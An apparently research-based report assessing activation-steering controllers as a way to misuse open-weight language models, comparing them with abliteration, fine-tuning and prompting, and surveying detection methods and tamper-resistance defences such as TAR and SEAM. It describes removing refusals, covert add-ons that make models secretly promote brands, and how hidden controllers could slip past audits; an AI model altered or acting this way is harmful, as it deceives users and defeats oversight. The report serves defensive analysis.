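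vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running the previous version, which has the same number of parameters, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or eight comparable ones from AMD. With Nvidia's earlier B200, the minimum is 16.

Memory is the main difficulty with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The computer has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters because different tokens use different ones. The model uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, so recording activations for the same 10,000 prompts would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, only 13 times the estimate for the small model.

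This hurdle keeps out hobbyists but not organised groups, which can rent such processors. If each cost $5 an hour, eight would cost $40, which a criminal business could easily afford. Hadley calls the size of these models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once somebody with the means serves a stripped model to customers, who would then need only an account.

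Kimi K3 has another feature that could make steering harder. According to vLLM, its layers receive a weighted mixture of earlier states instead of the plain sum that the steering formula relies on. A push added in an early layer might therefore reach later layers stronger or weaker than intended. Hegazy and colleagues tested only Llama and Mistral models, which use the plain sum, so their results may not carry over to a model built this way.

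### Lost ability

Any method that changes a model's behaviour can make it worse at other things. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) treats this trade-off as a central concern for both written instructions and steering. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites earlier findings that fixed steering directions pick up irrelevant features of the examples used to make them and generalise unreliably, and that prompting or fine-tuning often works better.

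A learned gate did less damage than a fixed strength in the tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, but a controller's advantage over a simple cut-off such as CAST is much less clear. On the three ability tests that Hegazy and colleagues ran, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.4% without steering, 70.5% with their controller and 69.6% with CAST. Mistral-7B averaged 58.8%, 56.2% and 56.6% under the same three conditions. Their controller produced far more refusals than CAST on two of the three safety tests, but it did not reliably preserve more of the model's ability.

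A well-chosen weight edit can also do less harm to a model's general performance than fixed steering. When *Steer2Edit* compared methods at the same level of general performance, its edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. That comparison used fixed steering, so it is only indirect evidence about controllers, but it suggests that a one-off edit can provide some of a controller's precision with nothing extra to run.

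### Five methods side by side

The table compares the methods from the point of view of someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model. The ability figures for fine-tuning come from the one-field adapter by Tan and colleagues, those for abliteration from Young, those for a fixed vector from Li and colleagues, and those for a controller from Hegazy and colleagues. These studies used different models and tests, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. "Untested" marks anything that none of the studies discussed here measured.

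| Method | Cost to prepare | Selectivity | How to undo it | Are the weights changed? | Damage to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Almost nothing | Can name the subjects it applies to; untested against a controller | Delete the text | No | Possible; no comparable figure |
| Fine-tuning | A few dollars to $200 in 2023 | High in one test, with some spillover into a neighbouring field | Detach the adapter or reload the original weights | Yes, or through an adapter | 0.6 points in one test |
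| Abliteration | A few hundred prompts and one graphics processor | Low, since it acts on every request | Reload the original weights | Yes | Usually small, but 53 points on a coding test after one aggressive edit |
| Fixed vector | Under a minute and fewer than 500 examples | Low, since it acts on every request | Switch it off | No | Up to 8.5 points on a knowledge test |
| Learned controller | One consumer graphics card | High when adding refusals or promoting a brand; untested for removing refusals in one field or for deception | Switch it off | No | Up to 4.4 points when adding refusals; untested separately when removing them |

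Ostermann and colleagues reach similar ratings from a survey of published work, though they call their ratings indicative. They rate steering as reversible and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. The steering methods closest to a controller are those that learn their intervention through training. Evidence is mixed on how efficiently these methods use data and computation, whereas steering by a simple difference of averages uses both efficiently.

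Anyone who keeps the original download can easily undo every method in the table. Reversibility matters more to someone who unknowingly receives an altered model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built fixed steering into the weights of five models, in some cases to remove refusals, and then fine-tuned them for ordinary purposes. The fine-tuning could undo much of the change in behaviour but almost none of the edit to the weights. A model may therefore behave normally again while still containing the edit. A controller is simpler to remove, if the recipient knows it's there.

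### Choosing the right baseline

The marginal risk of a technology is the harm people can do with it beyond what they could do without it. In arguments about language models and terrorism, the baseline is usually a search engine. Sceptics say the dangerous information was already on the internet, so a model that supplies it adds little risk.

Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reports that his organisation tested whether models add anything to a search of public sources. It collected what a competent person could find in those sources in a comparable time and graded models' answers against it. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the collected material, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. The pilot was small, but it counts against the view that models never add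 anything to a search.

The fair comparison for a controller is with a model whose refusals another method has removed, not with a search engine, because people who want such a model can already get one. Hadley's pilot included two of these models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. On that test, a controller could have raised compliance by at most 11 points over the first model and not at all over the second.

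### A ready supply of altered models

People who want such a model don't need to alter one themselves, because they only need to find one good copy that someone else has uploaded. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news outlet Transformer, reported that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. That is only about 0.2% of its public model repositories. The number of distinct models is probably lower, since people often upload the same one in several sizes and formats.

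The site's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but other altered models from the same publisher stayed up. The publisher claims that one of them, also based on GLM-5.3, refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, and it offers an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. So people are altering and sharing even the largest models.

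Others sell access, so the customer doesn't have to pay for hardware. The start-up that offers a Chinese laboratory's model without its refusals sells access openly, and criminals sell it too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) analyzes 212 real cases of malicious services built on language models, which customers used for tasks such as writing phishing emails and attack code. Some of these services ran on uncensored models.

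Nobody knows how most people use altered models, because people run them on their own computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives some anecdotes. Several people said they had used such models to generate pornography. On a cybercrime forum, one person recommended a tool for removing safeguards to another who wanted to make scam calls. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing.

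There is also legitimate demand for unrestricted models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, considers them effective tools for professionals who investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, particularly since nobody can control a model after its release.

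### Why a controller may add little to refusal removal

A controller adds little for someone who only wants a model to stop refusing, because stripped models are already available. Hadley agrees with researchers who argue that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. A stripped model on private hardware fits that description, and a controller fits it less well because someone has to train it for each model and run extra software alongside the model.

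A controller might still help when a model's refusals survive ordinary edits, as they did for the newer OLMo release in Young's comparison. But other people had already published an edited copy of that model that almost never refused. A controller might also help when editing a model's weights removes too much of its ability. If it stayed inactive on harmless requests, it could avoid part of that loss. But a misuser cares about the harmful requests, where the controller would have to act, and nobody has shown that it would preserve ability there.

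Someone who wants the model for a single kind of crime has little need for selectivity either. A fraudster, for example, is no worse off if the model will also explain how to pick locks.

### Where a controller may add more

Selectivity is useful when the model has to look normal to other people. The malicious add-on from Yan and colleagues strengthened models' refusals, as advertised, but also made them promote a brand. Abliteration could not have done that, because it only removes refusals. A fixed vector could push a model towards a brand, but it would do so on every request, and users would soon notice the brand appearing in answers to unrelated questions, such as maths problems.

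Fine-tuning is the stronger competitor. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter to change refusals in only one field, and someone could presumably train one to promote a brand when answering consumer questions. To find out what a controller adds, researchers would have to train both for the same selective task and compare their success, side effects and the resources they require. Until they do, the clearest difference is that a controller leaves the published weights unchanged and can be switched on and off without reloading the model. This is of some use to someone hiding a change from customers or business partners, but it hardly matters to someone who is the only user of their copy.

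The same precision could reduce the demand for models stripped of all refusals. 何 reports that Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, wants research into a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. For example, a controller could relax refusals only for a security team's own subject, so that the team would get the answers it needs while the model still refused requests about poisons.

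### Falling skill requirements

Marginal-risk arguments can go wrong when they are based only on experts. A skilled programmer who can already strip a model's safeguards gains nothing from an easier method, but many more people have bad intentions than have the skill to act on them. Suppose 1,000 people could make a certain change to a model themselves, and one in 1,000 of them would use it to hurt somebody. If a free download lets a million people make the same change, and the same share of them would use it to hurt somebody, the number of dangerous people rises from one to 1,000, even though the experts can do no more than before.

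Woodward similarly says in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards on their own, but that this is very different from offering stripped models to everyone without restriction. Hadley adds that a model may never give somebody drifting towards violence a complete plan, but may still help by correcting small mistakes and weakening their doubts over a long exchange.

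Automated tools and thousands of ready-made downloads have already eliminated most of the skill needed to remove refusals, so another method would make it only slightly easier. Making a controller for selective or hidden behaviours still takes research skills, and few people share steering files. An easy tool or a popular collection of add-ons would therefore change more for these behaviours than for refusals. It would also make more difference than cheaper hardware, because the five minutes of computation estimated above were never much of an obstacle.

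## Can anyone tell that a controller is running?

Whether someone can detect a running controller depends mostly on what they can see. A company that installs an add-on can record every activation, while a customer of a hosted model gets only text. Nearly all the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested detection on fixed vectors, altered inputs and swapped models rather than learned controllers.

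### The developer of the original model

A developer that releases a model's weights gets no signal when someone runs a private copy, with or without a controller. Every detection method needs something from whoever runs the model, such as files, activations or at least its answers, and a private user has no reason to supply them.

A device that checks itself would be an exception. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system in which protected hardware on a device repeatedly checks a few randomly chosen layers of the model and forces a reset if a check fails. The system also monitors the memory of the model's program to catch replaced parts or added fine-tuning adapters, which is close to looking for a controller. This could help a company that controls the device, but anyone can run an open-weight model on an ordinary computer without such a system.

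### The platform that hosts the files

A platform can compare a hash of the uploaded weights with the hash of the original. This check detects abliteration and any fine-tuning that alters the weights, but it doesn't show what the change does.

A hash of the model's weight file can't reveal a controller. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. An input of 3 gives an activation of 6. If a controller adds 1, the activation becomes 7, but the weight is still 2, so the hash is unchanged. Activations exist only while the model runs, so they are not in the file the platform hashes.

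*ShadowLogic* (2025) raises the same problem for changes to a model's computation graph, the list of operations that a program performs with the weights. It recommends hashing or signing the whole graph and keeping public registries of verified graphs. These checks would expose a controller built into the graph. If the controller came as a separate file with its own software to attach it, the platform would have to check the file and the software too.

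Scanning the add-on itself also has limits. Yan and colleagues argue that reviewers would find nothing wrong with their malicious add-on, because it behaves normally when tested on its advertised function. They want platforms to verify who uploads an add-on and to examine what it does to a model's activations and answers.

They also write that content filters and perplexity checks fail to catch such add-ons. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and garbled text usually scores high. They measured perplexity and found no significant difference from the unmodified model. For content filters, though, their audit table shows only that the eight steering libraries don't have any, not that a filter was tested and failed.

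### A company that installs an add-on

This company already knows that something is steering its model, but it needs to find out whether the add-on does anything that its description leaves out. It is in the best position to check because it can read the code, send the same requests with the add-on on and off, and record the activations.

Suppose the residual stream at some layer is (2, −1, 3) without the controller and (2.54, −1, 2.28) with it. The difference, (0.54, 0, −0.72), is the push the controller applied to the blackmail request in the earlier example. Two runs on the same text and hardware should otherwise agree almost exactly, so even a small push would be detectable.

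The comparison works only for requests on which the controller acts. A few dozen ordinary consumer questions would have exposed the brand promotion in the add-on from Yan and colleagues. Testers therefore need to try many kinds of request, including ones unrelated to the advertised purpose.

A company could also monitor activations continuously, without a second run for comparison. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. The researchers trained additions to the model's input, called frames, to push its activations in a chosen direction. The results are indirect evidence about controllers because the researchers didn't use a steering add-on.

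The monitor measures how far the activations lie along one direction and raises an alarm when this value leaves its usual range. For example, if the activations are h = (2, −1, 3) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0, −0.8), the value is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. Adding 2d to h increases the value to 0.8. If ordinary prompts give values between −2 and 0, the monitor raises an alarm.

When the monitor used the direction that a frame was trained on, it caught 91% to 100% of steered prompts, with a 5% false alarm rate. With randomly chosen directions, it typically caught only 6% to 49%. Monitors for related directions often worked too, because the directions overlapped. The method is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion but much less reliable when the company doesn't know what to look for.

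Steering can also disrupt a monitor designed to detect harmful requests rather than steering. Without steering, the refusal direction gave a randomly chosen harmful request a higher harmfulness score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. With a frame that made the model more compliant, this fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A company that relies on such a monitor should therefore check that it still works after installing an add-on.

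Even full access may not reveal what a push is for. *SteerCheck* audited a fixed vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector had a larger average effect than any of 320 random directions, which many researchers would accept as proof that it worked as labeled. The audit then compared it with 320 directions calculated from the same examples, but with the two sides of randomly chosen pairs swapped. Four of these had a larger effect, enough for the vector to fail the audit's strict test.

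All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original vector, so the label may still be correct. But the failure shows that labels are hard to verify, even for a fixed vector.

### A runtime defence without published results

Yan and colleagues propose a defence, called Scrubbing, that acts while the model runs. They describe it only in general terms, as suppressing abnormal interventions and correcting the path that activations take from layer to layer. It needs no retraining or list of known malicious add-ons. They state in the abstract, introduction and conclusion that it cuts the attack success rate by 80%.

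The paper contains no experiment that supports this number. Its evaluation asks three research questions, which cover weaknesses in the libraries, the add-on's two functions and the factors that affect its success. None of them concerns the defence, and no table, figure or appendix gives results for it.

The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of brand mentions. Cutting the 97.8% for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B by 80% would leave 19.6%, and subtracting 80 points would leave 17.8%. Both are below the original model's rate of 26.7%. The defence might suppress ordinary mentions of a brand too, or the figure may come from a rarer brand such as Mercedes, for which a reduction of that size would not push mentions below the original rate. The 80% remains an unsupported claim about how well runtime defences work until someone publishes the results.

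### Can the model itself notice?

A model could in principle report that something is changing its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to do this. They added fixed vectors for concepts such as "London" to the residual stream and fine-tuned the models to report whether anyone had injected a concept and, if so, which one. Some training examples had random noise or no vector. They tested the models on 121 new concepts.

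After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models raised a false alarm. Before training, none had detected more than about 8% of the injections.

The researchers explain detection as a problem of signal and noise. Activations differ from prompt to prompt anyway, so a push is easy to detect only if it is large compared with that normal variation. In the simplest case, with one number:

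signal-to-noise ratio = strength of the push / normal spread

Suppose the normal spread (the standard deviation) is 2 and the detector allows 5% false alarms. A push of 1 has a ratio of 0.5 to the spread, and the detector would catch it about 13% of the time. It would catch a push of 4 (a ratio of 2) about 64% of the time and a push of 8 (a ratio of 4) about 99% of the time. Detection rose similarly sharply in the experiments, going from almost nothing to over 90% on Gemma 2 9B as the steering became stronger.

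The models had also learned to recognise vectors similar to those used in training, rather than interference in general. When the researchers calculated vectors in other ways, detection was at least 64% for those that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors and below 10% for the rest. Nobody has tested whether the models would notice a learned controller, whose push can change from one token to the next.

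The trained models were also easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. The table gives percentages for the five models they tested this way.

| Model | Injections detected, before training | Injections detected, after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
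|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Part of this increase comes from how the researchers counted successes. Under very strong steering, the original models often produced gibberish, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. But the training also damaged the models. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although slightly weakening the adapter recovered 20 points without reducing detection.

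A developer who built this into a released model would therefore give up a lot for a warning that doesn't help the model resist. The warning would also be of little use on a private copy, where only the person who attached the controller would read it.

### Resistance without training

One model sometimes recovers from steering without any training to detect it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while a fixed vector pushed them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to describe standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation.

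Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of the 4,877 it gave a better answer than its first attempt. The four smaller models did better on a later attempt in fewer than 1% of their steered answers. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 trials. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to watch for going off topic raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

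The model probably detects its own strange text rather than the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and let it continue. The unsteered copy started the answer over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so reading the text was enough to trigger a correction.

The improvement after the correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 8.7 for answers that started from scratch. When the researchers instead supplied an on-topic passage of the same length, the score rose only to 30.4. Relevant text to continue from therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's exact wording or from some internal process that resists the steering.

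This resistance offers little protection against misuse. The experiments used vectors that made answers obviously irrelevant, and McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content. A model steered to recommend a certain brand when someone asks about soft drinks is still on topic, so its answer contains no obvious mistake for it to detect. Resistance could also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, including the honesty vectors that auditors use, because the model can't distinguish good steering from bad.

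### Testing a hosted model by its answers

Customers of a hosted model have the least evidence to go on. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many checks need activations or an honest report from the provider, which customers often can't get. Most research on verifying hosted models is about whether a company has secretly swapped the advertised model for a cheaper one. A controller is a different problem, because the company would be running the advertised model with something added.

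One approach compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt once to the service and typically 100 times to the trusted copy. The test then ranks the service's answer by how likely the copy was to produce it. If both run the same model, the ranks should spread evenly. If most fall near one end, something differs. The researchers tried the test on compressed, jailbroken, fine-tuned and replaced models, but not on steered ones.

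A controller that acted on most requests would probably show up in such a test because it changes which answers are likely, but a selective one might not. If a controller acts on 2% of requests, an auditor who sends 100 random prompts has an 87% chance of including at least one that it acts on. On average, though, only two answers would be affected, too few to shift the overall pattern much. The hard case in *API-TAIL* (2026) is similar, with a company using a substitute model for only a small share of requests, chosen at random. A controller instead responds to what people ask, so an auditor who suspects a particular bias can concentrate on the relevant questions.

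These tests are harder still because honest companies add their own instructions to prompts and choose different settings, both of which can change the answers. According to *CertClaim* (2026), comparing a service with a single reference setup can make an honest company look dishonest. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by looking at which tools a model chooses to call, such as a search function, rather than at its text. Their test caught the substitution in all 630 pairs of models they tried. It raised a false alarm 7% of the time when the service was running the right model with hidden instructions added.

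This tolerance is a drawback for detecting controllers, because a test that ignores the effect of hidden instructions may well ignore the effect of mild steering too. *CertClaim* adds that an altered model can still resemble the original more than any other model. A steered copy might therefore pass an identity check, and in a narrow sense the result would be correct.

### Checking the computation

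Stronger methods check how the model produced an answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company records the largest activations in the final layer and sends them as a 258-byte code for every 32 tokens. Someone with the weights then runs the same text through a trusted copy and compares the activations. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

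The study did not test steering, but its result for hidden prompts is encouraging. Like a controller, a hidden prompt changes the model's activations without changing its weights. A controller should therefore be detectable too if its effect on the activations lasts to the final layer.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out a gap in such methods. Matching activations show that the original model is consistent with the text, but not that it chose the text. They therefore also check the choice of each token. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, so the company and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance. The trusted copy then gives every possible token a score, and should pick the same one as the service:

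gap = score of the trusted copy's choice − score of the service's choice

Suppose the three best tokens score 5.2, 5.1 and 2.0. If the service chose the second, its score is 0.1 below the best, a gap that tiny rounding differences between computers could explain. Rounding could hardly explain the gap of 3.2 if the service chose the third. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly, while comparing activations needed only two tokens.

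A controller that changes what a model writes should produce large gaps, though Karvonen and colleagues didn't test one. They suggest checking a random sample of answers, because a wrong setup affects every answer. That reasoning doesn't hold for a controller that changes only some answers, which would need more checks or better-chosen ones. The method also requires the weights and the company's cooperation, so it suits open-weight models.

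Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, let the customer check several layers without rerunning the model. The company first sends a short code that commits it to the activations it computed, like a sealed envelope. The customer then chooses which layers to examine, and the company has to open those parts. For one incorrect layer, the chance of catching the error in a single answer is at least roughly:

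p × [1 − (1 − r)^k]

Here p is the chance that the customer examines that layer, r is the share of its numbers that are noticeably wrong, and k is how many of them the customer checks. With p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and k = 10, the customer has about a 45% chance of catching an error in one affected answer. Over ten affected answers, the chance of catching at least one error is over 99%.

The customer has to examine a layer where the controller adds to the activations, because later layers correctly process whatever vector they receive. Baser and colleagues choose some layers at random, so every layer has some chance of being inspected. In their tests, the method detected 96.0% of attacks such as injected noise and altered prompts, compared with 82.6% for the method from Ong and colleagues. Baser and colleagues' method added about 1% to the company's computing time. They didn't test steering, but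 injected noise is a fairly close substitute because it also changes the activations directly.

A mathematical proof of every operation would leave no such gaps, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### Attested hardware

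Another approach uses the computer's hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a processor can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware computes a code from the program and signs it, and a customer compares this code with the expected one. If the program includes a controller that the company didn't disclose, the codes won't match.

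This works only if the signed code covers everything that affects the answers, including the steering software and any file it loads. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed, but not what the device computes. It describes an extension that also certifies that a particular function ran on a particular input and produced a particular output.

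A match doesn't show that the program is harmless, either. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses that somebody still has to audit the source code and confirm it produces the program with that signature. If an approved program contains a controller, the auditors also need to find out what the controller does, which is the same problem a company faces with an add-on. The hardware can fail too. *πCreds* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access to it have extracted the signing keys, which makes the signatures worthless.

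Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. According to *πCreds*, many companies already run language models in protected hardware, often with little slowdown. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon, which sell the underlying technology, didn't offer this check through their main services for hosted models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document one. It estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for such checks within two to three years.

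## Do defences against fine-tuning hold when nothing is fine-tuned?

Two well-known defences against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, protect a model much less against abliteration, which edits out the model's refusals directly. In the main study, SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave some, but the estimates vary widely and the defended model was worse at ordinary tasks. The study tested abliteration rather than a learned controller, so its evidence about controllers is indirect.

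### An attacker who trains the weights

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on tamper resistance, considers only attackers who fine-tune. The attacker holds the weights and has a limited computing budget, enough for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. The defence succeeds if the model that has it is useful before the attack and still safe afterwards. Usefulness is required because a developer could otherwise resist any attack by filling the weights with noise.

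Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a model already has a lot of harmful knowledge from its first stage of training. An attacker may therefore not need to teach it anything. Fine-tuning often just removes the model's refusals, and a few harmful examples can be enough to do this. That made fine-tuning a reasonable first target for defences, but there are other ways to remove refusals.

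### TAR rehearses the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, includes simulated attacks in the developer's own training. In an inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In an outer loop, the developer measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer. Training reduces this total:

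loss = A × (average unsafety of the attacked copies) + B × (loss of ordinary ability)

A and B are fixed numbers that set the balance between the two terms. When the aim is to protect refusals, the first term is low if the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second term, measured on harmless text, adds the usual next-token prediction loss to the squared distance between the model's residual-stream vectors and those it had before this training. If a vector was (2, −1, 3) and is now (2, 0, 3), the distance adds 1 to the loss.

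To calculate exactly how the original weights affect the attacked copy, TAR would have to trace the effect through every step of the attack. It avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and the simulated attack moves it to 1.4. If the attacked copy would be safer with that weight at 1.3, TAR lowers the original weight by the same 0.1, to 0.9.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR worked best for suppressing dangerous knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B with TAR answered 35.2% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. TAR did much less to protect refusals. The attack success rate averaged 63.9% after five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The defended model also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of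 10 instead of 8.1.

### SEAM makes harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a different approach, SEAM, in which an attacker can still fine-tune the model on harmful data, but doing so ruins the model.

The method compares two gradients. One, g_h, measures how changes in the weights affect the loss on harmful answers, and the other, g_b, does the same for harmless answers. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to the training loss:

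cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (|g_h| × |g_b|)

If a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and harmless losses are g_h = (1, 2) and g_b = (2, 1), the cosine between the gradients is 0.8. A fine-tuning step on harmful data moves the weights against g_h, such as by −0.1 × (1, 2). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and the harmless loss by about 0.4, so the model gets better at both kinds of task. SEAM pushes the cosine towards −1. If g_b becomes (−2, −1), the cosine is −0.8, and the same step still lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 but raises the harmless loss by about 0.4, so an attacker who continues fine-tuning damages the model more with every step.

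Two other terms support this one. The first makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helped preserve its ordinary ability.

In one test, Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with kinds of harmful material they had not used to train the defence. After the strongest attack, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 77.5% and averaged 48.9% on general tests. The same attack effectively destroyed the model with SEAM, which scored zero for harmfulness and fell from 50.9% to 26.6% on the general tests.

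Wang and colleagues left one kind of attack for future research, in which the attacker trains the model for a harmful task while preserving its general ability. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a later study of defences for open-weight models, reports that such fine-tuning defeats tamper-resistance defences as a class.

### What the two losses leave out

TAR and SEAM both defend against harmful fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. TAR penalises unsafe behaviour at the weights an attacker would reach by fine-tuning, and SEAM shapes the gradients an attacker would follow. Activation steering changes activations instead of weights, and neither defence's loss has a term for that.

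The gap is clearest for SEAM, which damages the model only when someone takes gradient steps on harmful data. TAR's loss does include activations, but only on harmless text, where it keeps them close to their earlier values. It doesn't limit how a push can change the activations of a harmful request.

Defences against fine-tuning also don't cover abliteration, which changes the weights but edits them directly instead of following a gradient. Kuo and colleagues write that standard defences "place no constraint on the abliterated model".

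Both defences might still hold when nothing is fine-tuned. They alter the weights, so they might also change how the model represents refusal and happen to make refusal harder to remove.

### Abliterating the defended models

Kuo and colleagues trained TAR and SEAM versions of several small models, then attacked them in two ways that involve no fine-tuning: abliteration and supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests.

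| Requests | Attack | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| BeaverTails | Abliteration | 85 | 73 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | Abliteration | 97 | 96 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| HarmBench | Abliteration | 97 | 93 | 33 or 77 |

SEAM made almost no difference on AdvBench and HarmBench and only a modest one on BeaverTails. TAR did far better on BeaverTails, cutting the success of abliteration by more than two thirds.

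Two of the TAR results have two values because the paper reports different figures in different places for what appears to be the same test. The BeaverTails figure is the same in both places and the AdvBench figures differ slightly, but the HarmBench figures, 33% and 77%, are far apart. If 33% is right, abliteration hardly improved on the 29% that succeeded with no attack. If 77% is right, TAR stopped little. The paper does not explain the difference, so its HarmBench result for TAR is not much use until somebody corrects the figure or repeats the test.

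Supplying the opening words was a much weaker attack on these models. On BeaverTails, it succeeded 20% of the time without a defence, 6% with SEAM and 9% with TAR. It had more effect when combined with abliteration. On a smaller Llama model with SEAM, abliteration succeeded 41% of the time alone and 80% with the opening words supplied.

### Ninety-six attempts at each request

These abliteration rates are for an attacker who tries many versions of the edit. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions and counted a request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. If one version works on 30% of requests and another works on a different 30%, the two together score 60%, but someone who downloads only one of the edited models gets harmful answers to just 30%.

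They also measured what an attacker could do with fewer versions. In the table, "chosen" means they picked the versions that had worked best on a separate set of requests.

| Versions of the edit | SEAM, BeaverTails | TAR, BeaverTails | SEAM, AdvBench | TAR, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at random | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 chosen | 58 | 6 | 84 | 30 |
| 10 chosen | 70 | 15 | 96 | 52 |
| All 96 | 73 | 26 | 96 | 68 |

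Against SEAM, one well-chosen edit achieved most of what the full search did. TAR resisted single edits much better on BeaverTails, where the best one succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 5% without an attack. On AdvBench, one chosen edit raised the success rate against TAR from 4% to 30%. The headline figures for TAR therefore depend heavily on the attacker making many edited copies and picking out the useful answers.

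### Why TAR helped, and what it cost

TAR partly resisted abliteration even though its training didn't include it. Kuo and colleagues suggest that this is because TAR makes a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. When they plotted the activations of abliterated models in two dimensions, the two kinds of request were furthest apart with TAR, closer together with SEAM and closest without a defence. The models' resistance to abliteration followed the same order, but three models are too few to establish a cause.

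TAR's effect on the model's ability may also be part of the explanation. The TAR model scored 47.4% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. Abliteration then lowered its score for following everyday instructions from 28.9 to 21.6, while the other two models improved slightly. A model that answers badly produces fewer answers that a judge would count as harmful. Kuo and colleagues did not separate this effect from real resistance, so some of the 26% may reflect lost ability.

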